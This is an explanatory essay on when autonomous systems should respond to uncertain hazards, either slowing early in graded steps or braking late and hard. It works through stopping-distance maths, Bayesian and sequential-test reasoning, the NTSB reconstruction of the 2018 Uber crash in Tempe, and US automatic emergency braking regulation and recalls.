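# Early graded caution and late all-or-nothing action in autonomous systems

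## The choice between slowing early and braking late

An automated car on a city street approaches a parked van that could hide a person from its sensors. The car can slow down a little now, in case somebody is there, or it can hold its speed and brake as hard as possible if somebody steps out. Any autonomous system that acts on incomplete information faces some version of this choice, but engineers have studied it most closely in driving, where the harm from a wrong choice is easy to see. The question drew wide public attention in 2018, when an automated Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

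A *belief* is the set of probabilities that a system assigns to the possible states of the world and updates as evidence arrives. The car might put 20% on a pedestrian behind the van and 80% on empty pavement. A *false alarm* is a response to a hazard that does not exist, such as braking when the pavement is empty. Easing off slightly is a *hedge*, an action that is acceptable in both cases but best in neither. The best action is to keep going if the pavement is empty and to stop if somebody is about to step out. *Commitment* is the point after which the car can no longer switch to the plan that suits the other case. For a moving car, that point depends on physics.

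### Stopping distance

A car travelling at speed v needs a distance

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

to stop, where t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration once they do. Take t = 0.5 seconds and a = 7 m/s², which is also the maximum braking rate in *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023), a simulation study of emergency braking. At 15 m/s (54 km/h) the car needs about 23.6 m. At 10 m/s (36 km/h) it needs about 12.1 m.

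If a person appears 20 m ahead, the faster car travels 7.5 m before its brakes act, has 12.5 m left to brake in, and hits the person at about 7 m/s. The slower car stops with nearly 8 m to spare. It slowed more than it had to, because it could have stopped within 20 m from any speed up to about 13.6 m/s, so slowing by a tenth of the original speed would have been enough. If the person appears only 12 m ahead, both cars hit the person, the slower one at a little over 1 m/s and the faster one at nearly 13 m/s.

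The delay t matters as much as the brakes. Irwin Mitchell's *Road Traffic Offence Information* gives the official British stopping distance at 30 mph as 23 m, which implies braking only slightly weaker than 7 m/s². The official figures also assume a reaction time of 0.67 seconds, which looks optimistic. *Stopping distances*, from the road safety charity Brake, reports that the research body TRL reviewed the academic literature and put the average driver's thinking time at 1.5 seconds. With that delay, the 15 m/s car needs 38.6 m to stop and covers more than half of that distance before braking starts. Fast reactions are therefore an automated car's main advantage if it is to brake late. But t has to include the time the system takes to decide. A car that reacts in half a second and then waits another second to be sure has the same delay as the average driver.

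Slowing early for a single parked van adds little time to a trip. Easing from 15 to 10 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s², passing the van over 20 m and speeding up again at the same rate adds about a second and a half. On a street lined with parked vehicles, the delay can be longer because the car may never get back to its old speed. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) derives a speed limit that would let an automated car stop for a person emerging from between parked vehicles. Even without worst-case assumptions, the resulting speeds were far below normal. According to the paper, prudent human drivers do not usually pass parked cars that slowly. A vehicle that did would hold up traffic and frustrate the drivers behind it.

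### How early, and how strongly

How early an autonomous system responds is separate from whether its response is graded, meaning that it varies in strength, or all-or-nothing. People arguing about cautious machines tend to merge the two questions. A car that brakes fully at a 5% chance of a pedestrian has an all-or-nothing response with a low threshold, so it acts early. A car can also vary how hard it brakes but start late.

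| | Graded response | All-or-nothing response |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Speed falls as the estimated risk behind the van rises | Speed drops to one fixed low value near any van |
| Late | Light braking once a pedestrian is in view, full braking if the gap closes | No change until the last moment at which the car can still stop, then full braking |

The braking system in *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* is graded but acts late. In one run the car travels at a steady 22.2 m/s, without adjusting for what might be out of sight, until it detects a pedestrian 55 m ahead. It then brakes at 4 m/s², increases to 7 m/s² only when the remaining distance has shrunk to the minimum it needs, and stops in time.

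*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) simulates a case that belongs at the bottom right of the table. A car approaches the crest of a hill at 14 m/s while its view shrinks from 50 m to 15 m, and there may be a stationary vehicle beyond the crest. The first planner ignores hidden traffic, keeps its speed, and cannot stop in time if a vehicle comes into view. The second adds a safety filter, a component that passes a controller's commands through and changes them only when safety requires it. The filter does nothing for two seconds, then triggers emergency braking whether or not a vehicle is there. If the road is clear, the car accelerates hard until the filter intervenes again. The third planner accounts for the possible hidden vehicle from the start, slows early, and never needs the filter.

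The second and third cars both avoid the collision. In this experiment, the benefit of slowing early is a smoother ride and probably fewer surprises for whoever is following. The result does not show that late braking is unsafe, at least when the filter's assumptions hold.

A last line of defence can also act smoothly. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) contrasts filters that switch to a fallback at the edge of the safe region with filters that continually compute the smallest correction that keeps the system safe. Switching filters interfere least in principle, but they can produce jerky motion when the main controller keeps steering back towards the edge. Correcting filters are smooth. An engineer can choose either kind without changing their view of how much hidden pedestrians matter.

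*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) also tested early all-or-nothing action, in simulations of a car passing an obstacle that hides a pedestrian. A purely reactive planner collided in 82% of runs. Adding a fixed rule that forced the car down to a constant low speed near the obstacle reduced this to 41%, while a planner that tracked its belief about the pedestrian collided in 5%. The fixed rule worked well when pedestrians hesitated, but the car still collided in 87% of runs when they rushed out at the last moment, so responding early was not enough to ensure a good response. The difference between the fixed rule and the belief-based planner can't be attributed to grading alone, because the latter could also swerve wide and simulated bad outcomes such as a sudden surge or reversal.

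### A decision with a hidden state

Researchers usually formalise the van problem as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). The *states* are the ways the world might be, such as a pedestrian being present or absent and the car having a certain position and speed. The *actions* here are braking, accelerating and perhaps steering, and each moves the world to a new state with some probability. The system never sees the full state. It gets only *observations*, such as a camera image in which the van blocks the view, and uses them to maintain a belief. Delay, harsh braking and collision each have a *cost* (many papers use rewards instead, which are costs with the sign reversed). A solution is a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every belief, and the best policy has the lowest expected total cost over time.

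The belief changes by Bayes' rule. Write H for "a pedestrian is behind the van" and o for the latest observation. Then

P(H | o) = P(o | H)·P(H) / ( P(o | H)·P(H) + P(o | not H)·P(not H) )

Suppose the car starts with a 20% belief that a pedestrian is there, and its sensors pick up movement under the van. If such movement shows up 60% of the time when a pedestrian is there and 10% of the time when nobody is, the belief rises to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08), or 60%. If the sensors had picked up no movement, it would have fallen to 10%.

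If the van blocks the view completely, seeing nobody is equally likely whether or not a pedestrian is there, so the belief should stay at 20%. This is easy to get wrong in software. When Chen and colleagues removed the part of their system that preserves this belief while the view is blocked, the estimated chance of a pedestrian decayed to zero during the approach. The car sped up and hit the pedestrian who then appeared.

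A system with the right belief about a hidden hazard can slow early without being explicitly programmed to do so. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2024) models a human driver passing a double-parked vehicle at 10 m/s. Given a 20% belief that a pedestrian is hidden behind the vehicle, the model slows until it can see behind it, then speeds up again. Given a 0% belief, it does not slow. When the simulated car could also move sideways, it drifted left for a better view and resolved the uncertainty about a second sooner. No pedestrian was present in any of these runs, so each slowdown was strictly a false alarm, even though slowing was the right response to a 20% belief. Some false alarms are to be expected when a system acts under uncertainty, and their occurrence alone does not show that it is badly tuned.

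Early action is not always best under this framework, however. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) uses a standard puzzle in which an agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a treasure. Opening the right door scores 10, opening the wrong one scores −100, and listening scores −1 and gives the correct answer 85% of the time. The expected score for opening a door is −45 at the start, −6.5 after one listen, and about 6.7 after two listens that agree. The agent should therefore wait until it is nearly sure and then act in full, which is a pure case of *threshold action*.

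The puzzle has that answer because the agent cannot open a door partway and listening brings it no closer to the tiger. But a car can brake lightly, and at 15 m/s it uses up 15 m of road for every second it spends gathering evidence.

### Three views of what to do

On the first view, the system should wait for strong evidence and then respond in full. Most parked vans hide nobody, so a car that reacts to each of them will produce far more false alarms than rescues. Overcautious driving can also be dangerous, because behaviour that no human driver would show can surprise other road users, as Engström and colleagues also note. Automatic emergency braking, already on many cars, follows this logic by braking when a crash is imminent. A US rule issued in 2024 requires it on new light vehicles, but the regulator now wants to move the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, as Perez reported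 in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026).

The second view favours *graded caution*, slowing in proportion to the estimated risk, which is close to what learner drivers are taught. Under rule 117 of The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the official British guidance, the safest way to brake in normal circumstances is "early and lightly". Under rule 126, drivers should be able to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) builds on a similar observation that expert drivers typically adjust their speed rather than their path near parked vehicles. Its planner sets the permitted speed according to a measure of risk from the hidden area.

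In simulations by Chen and colleagues, raising the car's starting belief that a pedestrian was present from 0 to 20%, 40% and 80% cut collisions from 75% of runs to 29%, 12% and 5%, but increased the average time for a successful pass from 6.4 to 8.7 seconds. These figures make caution look better than it is, because somebody enters the road in all five pedestrian behaviours tested, so the results don't include time lost by slowing beside an empty pavement.

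The third view favors contingency planning, in which the system makes a first move that suits every outcome and commits later. For example, *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a scripted expert driver to train models that turn camera images into driving commands. Each scene with a hidden pedestrian has a matching scene without one. The expert slows identically in both until the moment the pedestrian would emerge. It then brakes if the pedestrian appears, and otherwise holds its reduced speed past the danger point before accelerating.

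The second and third views can look the same to an observer, since the car slows before the van in both, but they set the speed differently. If the chance of a pedestrian drops from 20% to 2%, a car that slows in proportion to risk will go faster. A car that must be able to stop for whatever emerges will keep the same speed, because the distance it needs has not changed. The early-slowing planner of Nyberg and colleagues follows this stricter rule. It optimises for an empty road but accepts a move only if a safe fallback exists against any hidden vehicle the model allows, however unlikely that vehicle is.

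How much delay to accept for more safety is partly a value judgement, but better planning can sometimes improve both. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, simulated a car that had to cross a four-lane motorway while estimating how aggressive the surrounding drivers were. Compared with simpler planners, some overconfident and some conservative, planning that accounted for uncertainty about those drivers typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half. Some apparent disputes about caution may therefore be about poor use of information.

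Software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, face the same choice. Suppose somebody tells an agent to clear old files from a shared drive, and it finds a folder that a colleague may still need. It can delete the folder, take a more careful step such as archiving it, or stop and ask a human to decide, which is called *escalation*. A needless question is a false alarm, and permanent deletion is commitment. Unlike the car, the agent has no momentum, so it can often wait. But it won't learn whether anyone needs the folder just by waiting; it has to look further or ask.

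## The Tempe crash, second by second

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, outside a crosswalk, when a Volvo XC90 hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) was testing its own driving system on the car, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

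The system is no longer in use. ATG had changed much of it by the time testing resumed in December 2018, and two years later Aurora (2020), another automated-vehicle developer, announced that it was acquiring ATG.

### What the car recorded

Radar picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 m) away and travelling at 44 mph. She was already on the road, and nothing blocked the car's view of her. The hidden state was therefore what the object was and where it was going, whereas with the parked van it was whether anything was there. From 5.2 seconds before impact onwards, the classifications came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

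| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
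| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The car lost a little speed from 1.5 seconds onwards, but only because it had a right turn planned at the next junction.

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. Without those positions, the software could not measure the object's speed, so it predicted that the object would stay still. If the classification then stayed the same, the software assumed the object had the usual goal for its type, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to travel along that lane. Under both predictions, the object stayed out of the car's path.

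Her earlier positions would have been enough for a better prediction. At 5.6 seconds before impact she was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central reservation, and at 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane. Based on the NTSB's lane widths, she had covered roughly 3 m in 1.7 seconds, a brisk walk. If she continued at that speed and in that direction for another 3.9 seconds, she would be in the right-hand lane, in front of the car, when it arrived.

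### The rules behind the missing response

The NTSB describes the software as generating several possible trajectories for each object, but the recorded data show only one in use at a time. The car acted throughout as if its current prediction were true, and until 1.5 seconds before impact, no prediction put the object in the car's lane. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on conflicting goals in automated vehicles, treats the crash as a failure to trade accuracy against speed, with the car unable to resolve conflicting sensor readings in time. That is only partly right, because the car wasn't waiting to be sure before it acted.

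The software also was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's observed motion, but only if it consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. It ignored unknown objects unless they were directly in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, with Herzberg partly in the lane, it planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

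According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation, an emergency was any situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so the second limit restricts how quickly braking can build up. At 5 m/s³, the car needs 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s (about 45 mph) within both limits takes roughly 42 m. The car was that far from the pedestrian about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software still classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

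An emergency triggered *action suppression*, in which the system withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. ATG told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, which could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. If the danger remained after that second and braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed. If such braking could not prevent the collision, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually, and would not brake at its maximum just to soften the impact.

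The system's response therefore grew with the danger up to a point and then weakened. It could brake fairly hard, but not when a collision had become unavoidable within its limits. Early accounts simplified this. METRO Magazine, covering the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported that the system recognized the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact and that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control.

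At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 m from her. Police tests found that it could brake at 0.92 g (9 m/s²) on that road, enough to stop in about 21 m if the brakes acted instantly. With a quarter-second delay, it would have hit her at about 8 m/s (17 mph). With braking that built up at only 5 m/s³, the system's jerk limit, it would have hit her at around 14 or 15 m/s, compared with the actual 17.4 m/s. Removing the one-second suppression alone would have achieved little, because the jerk limit was nearly as damaging. When the suppression ended at 0.2 seconds before impact, the car was less than 4 m from her and had only a gradual slowdown planned. NTSB could not tell whether that slowdown began before the operator took the wheel.

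### What mild braking would have changed

Suppose the car had started to brake gently at 4 or 3 seconds before impact. NTSB puts it 243 feet (74 m) from the point of impact at 3.9 seconds. At 20 m/s, that means about 76 m at 4 seconds and 56 m at 3 seconds. A car that brakes steadily at a rate a over a distance d ends up with speed v, where

v² = 20² − 2ad

The estimates below assume that the braking reaches its full rate at once, replaces the slowing for the turn, and continues until the car stops or reaches the point of impact.

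| Braking starts | Rate | Speed at the point of impact | Arrival compared with the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s before | 2 m/s² | 9.8 m/s (22 mph) | 1.1 s later |
| 4 s before | 3 m/s² | Stops about 9 m short | Never arrives |
| 3 s before | 2 m/s² | 13.3 m/s (30 mph) | 0.4 s later |
| 3 s before | 3 m/s² | 8.0 m/s (18 mph) | 1.0 s later |

The later arrival matters as well as the lower speed, because Herzberg was still walking. At her estimated pace, she would have gone nearly 2 m further in an extra 1.1 seconds. That might just have been enough for her and the bicycle to get clear, because the car hit her slightly to the right of its centre. An extra 0.4 seconds probably would not have been enough. If the braking had built up at the system's jerk limit, the car would have needed another 4 to 6 m in each case, and in the second row it would still have stopped before reaching her.

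All of these rates are far below that of an emergency stop, but something would still have had to trigger the braking. At 4 seconds the software classified Herzberg as a stationary vehicle outside the car's path, and she was only about to enter the neighbouring lane. A graded rule would have had to treat the unstable classification itself as a sign of risk, and we can't tell from this one trip how often such a rule would have slowed the car for harmless objects.

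Late, hard braking could also have saved Herzberg. The XC90 came with Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever ATG's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated the crash with its braking active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the time of the original impact. The car missed her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to move out of its path, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, and the pedestrian function was rated only up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed. However, the NTSB also cites a track test at the speed of the crash by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation. A standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

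### The person meant to step in

ATG's design relied on the operator in the situations where the software suppressed its own response. This was a form of escalation to a human, but the system gave no alert when suppression began, so the operator had to notice the hazard unaided. The first warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after. During the trip, she looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving.

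NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to avoid the crash. That estimate looks conservative because NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed for a full stop from the time to impact. A car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover in the same time at constant speed. NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed ATG's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

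Her inattention was also foreseeable. People are bad at watching an automated system for rare failures, and they get worse as the failures become rarer. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, she had driven the same test loop 73 times. In autumn 2017, ATG had cut the crew from two people to one, removing the colleague who might have noticed the hazard or her phone.

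In 2019 prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled a civil case with the family (Ryan et al., *What's my role?*, 2024). The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023).

### What the company changed

ATG shortened the suppression period in stages and then removed it. In an emergency, the revised system braked even when braking could only soften the impact. The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³, which let braking reach 7 m/s² in about a third of a second. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it included crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Two people rode in each car, and a camera alerted the driver and a supervisor if the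 driver looked away for several seconds.

ATG then ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. ATG reported that this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross in front of the car. According to the company, it would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact and prevented the crash. The test is weak evidence of how the software would have handled other pedestrians, because ATG ran it itself on a case its engineers already knew in detail. The timing is plausible, though, since steady braking at under 3 m/s² from that point would have stopped the car in time.

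ATG also reported that removing suppression had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 m to stop from 25 mph and 29 m from 45 mph, so at the lower speed the software can wait until an object is much closer before deciding. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the original worry was justified at 45 mph.

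### Design and frequency

This one crash can establish a design flaw, because the failure followed from written rules and the same sensor readings would have produced it again. It is much less useful for choosing between early and late responses, because very different changes might each have saved Herzberg. Either gentle braking 4 seconds before impact or Volvo's hard braking at 1.4 seconds could have done so. ATG's revised software braked early because it predicted her path correctly, without any general rule to slow down under uncertainty.

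One crash also cannot show how often such failures happen. ATG's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. If every run had carried the same risk, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of fatal crashes would be from about 1 in 9,000 runs to 1 in 2 million. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because ATG was changing the software as it tested.

Between September 2016 and March 2018, ATG's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, unlike in Tempe, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Needless braking by the test cars could explain these collisions, but so could inattention by the drivers behind, and the NTSB gives no breakdown of causes.

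*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes another late response, by a Cruise robotaxi that commanded braking 0.25 seconds before it hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Braking 0.78 seconds beforehand would have prevented the contact. Late responses were therefore not unique to Uber, but two cases don't show how often they happen.

Measuring a rate takes repeated trials. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested the driving system Autoware.Universe on 72 versions of an encounter with a right-turning vehicle, three times each. The system collided in 6 of the 216 runs (2.8%) and did not brake in any of the six, although braking within the test's limit could have avoided the collision. One version produced a collision in all three runs, while two others did so in only some of their runs. The 2.8% applies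 to these staged encounters, and converting it to a rate for public roads would require knowing how often each one occurs in traffic.

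## The case for waiting until the evidence is strong

Uber's engineers made their car withhold emergency braking for a second because they feared false alarms. The delay was badly designed, but the fear was reasonable because when real hazards are rare, most alarms from even a very good detector are false.

### Rare hazards and repeated looks

If 1 encounter in 10,000 is a real hazard, and a detector is right 99% of the time whether or not a hazard is present, then a single alarm means only about a 1% chance of a hazard. A million encounters would contain 100 hazards, and the detector would signal 99 of them, but it would also signal in about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless encounters.

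The probability of a hazard rises quickly with repeated alarms. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, and each alarm multiplies them by 99, because an alarm is 99 times as likely when a hazard is present as when there is none. The table shows what happens if the car responds only after a given number of alarms in a row, assuming the detector's errors on different looks are independent.

| Alarms required | Chance that the hazard is real | False responses per million encounters | Hazards missed out of 100 |
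|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9,999 | 1 |
| 2 | 49.5% | 100 | 2 |
| 3 | 99% | 1 | 3 |

A car that looks ten times a second takes its third look 0.2 seconds after its first. At 15 m/s, it travels 3 m in that time. If it waits for the third look before responding, it makes one false response instead of about 10,000. It misses two more hazards in the first three looks, but it will usually catch them if it keeps looking.

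Even a low probability of a hazard can justify acting immediately. If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for nothing, a car that has to decide immediately should brake whenever the chance of a hazard exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. It should then brake on the first alarm, even though that alarm is probably false. Waiting is better only because the delay for another look does so little harm and the look may well change the decision. The case for late action therefore depends at least as much on the *value of information*, the expected improvement from learning something before deciding, as on the base rate.

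### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how long to go on looking while he was part of a wartime research group at Columbia University. His problem was quality control, where an inspector wants to accept or reject a batch after testing as few items as possible. His *sequential probability ratio test* tracks how much better one hypothesis explains the evidence than the other. For a hazard H and looks o₁ to oₙ, the ratio is

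Λₙ = P(o₁, …, oₙ | H) / P(o₁, …, oₙ | not H)

The test has two stopping thresholds. If the ratio reaches the upper threshold A, the system concludes that the hazard is real and acts. If the ratio falls to the lower threshold B, the system dismisses the hazard. Anywhere in between, it takes another look. A designer can set the thresholds from the error rates that seem tolerable:

A ≈ (1 − β)/α and B ≈ β/(1 − α)

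Here α is the probability of acting when there is no hazard, and β is the probability of dismissing a real one.

With the 99% detector, suppose the system acts once alarms outnumber clear looks by three and dismisses the hazard once clear looks outnumber alarms by one. It acts in about one harmless encounter in a million and dismisses about 1% of real hazards. It takes an average of 1.02 looks when there is no hazard and 3.02 when there is. A test with a fixed number of looks would need five to keep both error rates as low.

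Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low as this one's needs fewer looks on average, whether or not the hazard is real. The theorem does not determine which error rates to choose. The test also allows only two final answers, so it leaves out a car's option to brake lightly while it keeps looking.

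The ratio also becomes much less favourable if the looks are not independent. Suppose one false alarm in ten is caused by something, such as a shadow or a metal plate in the road, that triggers the detector on every look. Three alarms in a row then mean about a 9% chance of a hazard instead of 99%, and more looks of the same kind don't raise it.

Checking a sensor against a different kind of sensor helps more than taking another reading from the same one. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Emergency Braking* describes a televised demonstration in which a Mercedes-Benz S-Class failed to detect another car and hit it. The company's engineers later said the building's steel interior had interfered with the radar. By 2013 some carmakers were checking radar against cameras. Sunlight and wet roads can cause errors in cameras, but steel walls presumably do not.

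### Why a deadline lowers the threshold

Wald's theory also assumes that every observation carries the same penalty and that the system can keep observing indefinitely. Under these assumptions, the best thresholds stay fixed. A car approaching a hazard, however, must decide while it can still stop.

Take the same detector, and again treat a missed hazard as 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. Assume for simplicity that waiting for another look does no harm before the deadline. At the deadline, the car should brake if the chance of a hazard exceeds 0.1%. One look earlier, it should brake only if it would still brake after a clear next look, since otherwise it loses nothing by waiting. A clear look divides the odds of a hazard by 99, so the odds must be 99 times as high as the deadline threshold. The same reasoning applies to each earlier look.

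| Looks left before the deadline | Brake now if the chance of a hazard exceeds |
|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 90.7% |
| 1 | 9.0% |
| 0 | 0.1% |

After a single alarm, the chance of a hazard is 1%. That is a reason to wait if the system has at least one look left, but to brake if it has none. If waiting itself does harm, the earlier thresholds for braking are lower, but the threshold at the deadline stays the same.

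At 15 m/s, a car needs about 23.6 m to stop. If the detector first signals at 40 m, the car has 1.1 seconds to gather evidence before it must brake, but at 25 m it has only about a tenth of a second. Waiting until nearly sure is reasonable only in the first case, so a fixed confirmation period is hard to defend. ATG's one-second suppression was worse because it began just before the deadline for braking.

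### False braking on the road

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the largest practical trial of late, hard action. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that nearly all new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States now have it. IIHS also estimates that AEB halves front-to-rear crashes and cuts pedestrian crashes by about a quarter, figures that appear in the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. A system can evidently wait until a crash is imminent and still prevent many crashes.

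Early systems braked so late that a journalist who tried one for IEEE Spectrum in 2013 compared it to a teenager testing their reflexes. A manager at the supplier Valeo told the journalist that carmakers were holding back partly to win drivers' trust.

Needless braking has since led to several investigations and recalls. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes a four-year inquiry into "phantom braking" in Teslas. This braking occurred under cruise control and Autopilot, and NHTSA treats it as distinct from AEB. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) concerns AEB on Daimler heavy trucks. NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers Hyundai's recall and an earlier one by General Motors.

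| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Crashes reported | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–22 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | Closed without action in June 2026 |
| Daimler heavy trucks, 2017–22 | About 250,000 | 347 | 24 | Upgraded investigation since October 2025 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz, 2025–26 | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | Recall in May 2026 |
| General Motors midsize trucks | Nearly 56,000 | 234 | 4 | Earlier recall |

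One of the Daimler reports involved a death. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026) shows that the regulator was still asking the company for data in April 2026. Accardi's *Key Honda Safety System Under Investigation For Causing Crashes* describes a similar inquiry covering more than 290,000 Hondas, with 412 reports.

These complaint counts can't be turned into rates of false braking per mile, because many drivers never report a false alarm, while publicity prompts others to do so. In the Tesla case, complaints to the regulator rose around the time of a recall and news coverage. Uneven reporting also makes it risky to compare the rows.

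NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, as one would expect if the radar had been catching some of the cameras' mistakes. Among the Daimler trucks, one supplier's system had a significantly lower claim rate than the others on the same models. So some false alarms come from poor sensing or software, and better engineering could remove them without making the vehicle respond later.

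Why did so many Tesla reports include no crash? Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within 1 to 3 seconds, and the driver then overrode it with the accelerator. If the driver behind reacts after a time τ and then brakes in the same way, the gap between the cars shrinks by

Δv × τ

where Δv is the speed that the front car loses. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a loss of 20 mph takes about 13 m out of the gap. A driver following one second behind at 65 mph has 29 m. But a false emergency stop from 15 m/s in a city takes away 22.5 m, and a driver following one second behind has only 15 m. The rear-end danger comes mainly from large false responses, so a system that can only brake fully needs strong evidence before it does so. A driverless car also has nobody on board to press the accelerator.

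False alarms may lead drivers to switch the system off, and then it prevents no crashes. Several cities and safety groups urged NHTSA to forbid an off switch, saying it would reduce the safety benefits. Some carmakers and the dealers' association wanted one, to reduce customers' dissatisfaction. The dealers cited a Consumer Reports survey in which only 59% of respondents were satisfied with their AEB. That is weak evidence of how many drivers would use the switch, since a dissatisfied owner may still leave the system on. NHTSA accepted that false alarms cause complaints but held that carmakers should fix the false alarms instead of letting drivers turn AEB off.

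### The US rule

The American rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), sets limits on both missed hazards and false alarms. Its text appears in the eCFR, the online version of the federal code, as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. A light vehicle must brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at speeds from 10 to 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and from 10 to 73 km/h for a pedestrian. In track tests it must avoid contact, for example by stopping for a stationary vehicle from any speed up to 80 km/h without help from the driver. The rule bars manufacturers from fitting a general off switch, with exceptions for police vehicles and for uses such as towing.

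Two tests check for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover holes at roadworks. In the other, it passes between two stationary vehicles in the neighbouring lanes. The car fails if it adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more of deceleration to any braking by the driver. NHTSA concedes that the two tests are far from comprehensive, so a car could pass both and still brake needlessly elsewhere.

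Consumer Reports wanted a limit of zero, arguing that passengers notice braking at 0.25 g and that it could confuse or distract the driver. The regulator replied that very light braking is hard to measure and unlikely to cause a crash. The regulator's tolerance for light braking weakens the case for doing nothing until the evidence is strong, because it allows braking at 2 m/s², which could have nearly halved the Tempe car's impact speed.

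Carmakers objected mainly that a no-contact test forces a car to brake before it has strong evidence. Honda said current systems would have to intervene when their recognition was much less reliable. The industry's trade association proposed requiring no contact with pedestrians only up to 30 km/h. At higher speeds, it would have allowed an impact at up to 25 km/h, which it said kept the risk of serious injury well below 10%.

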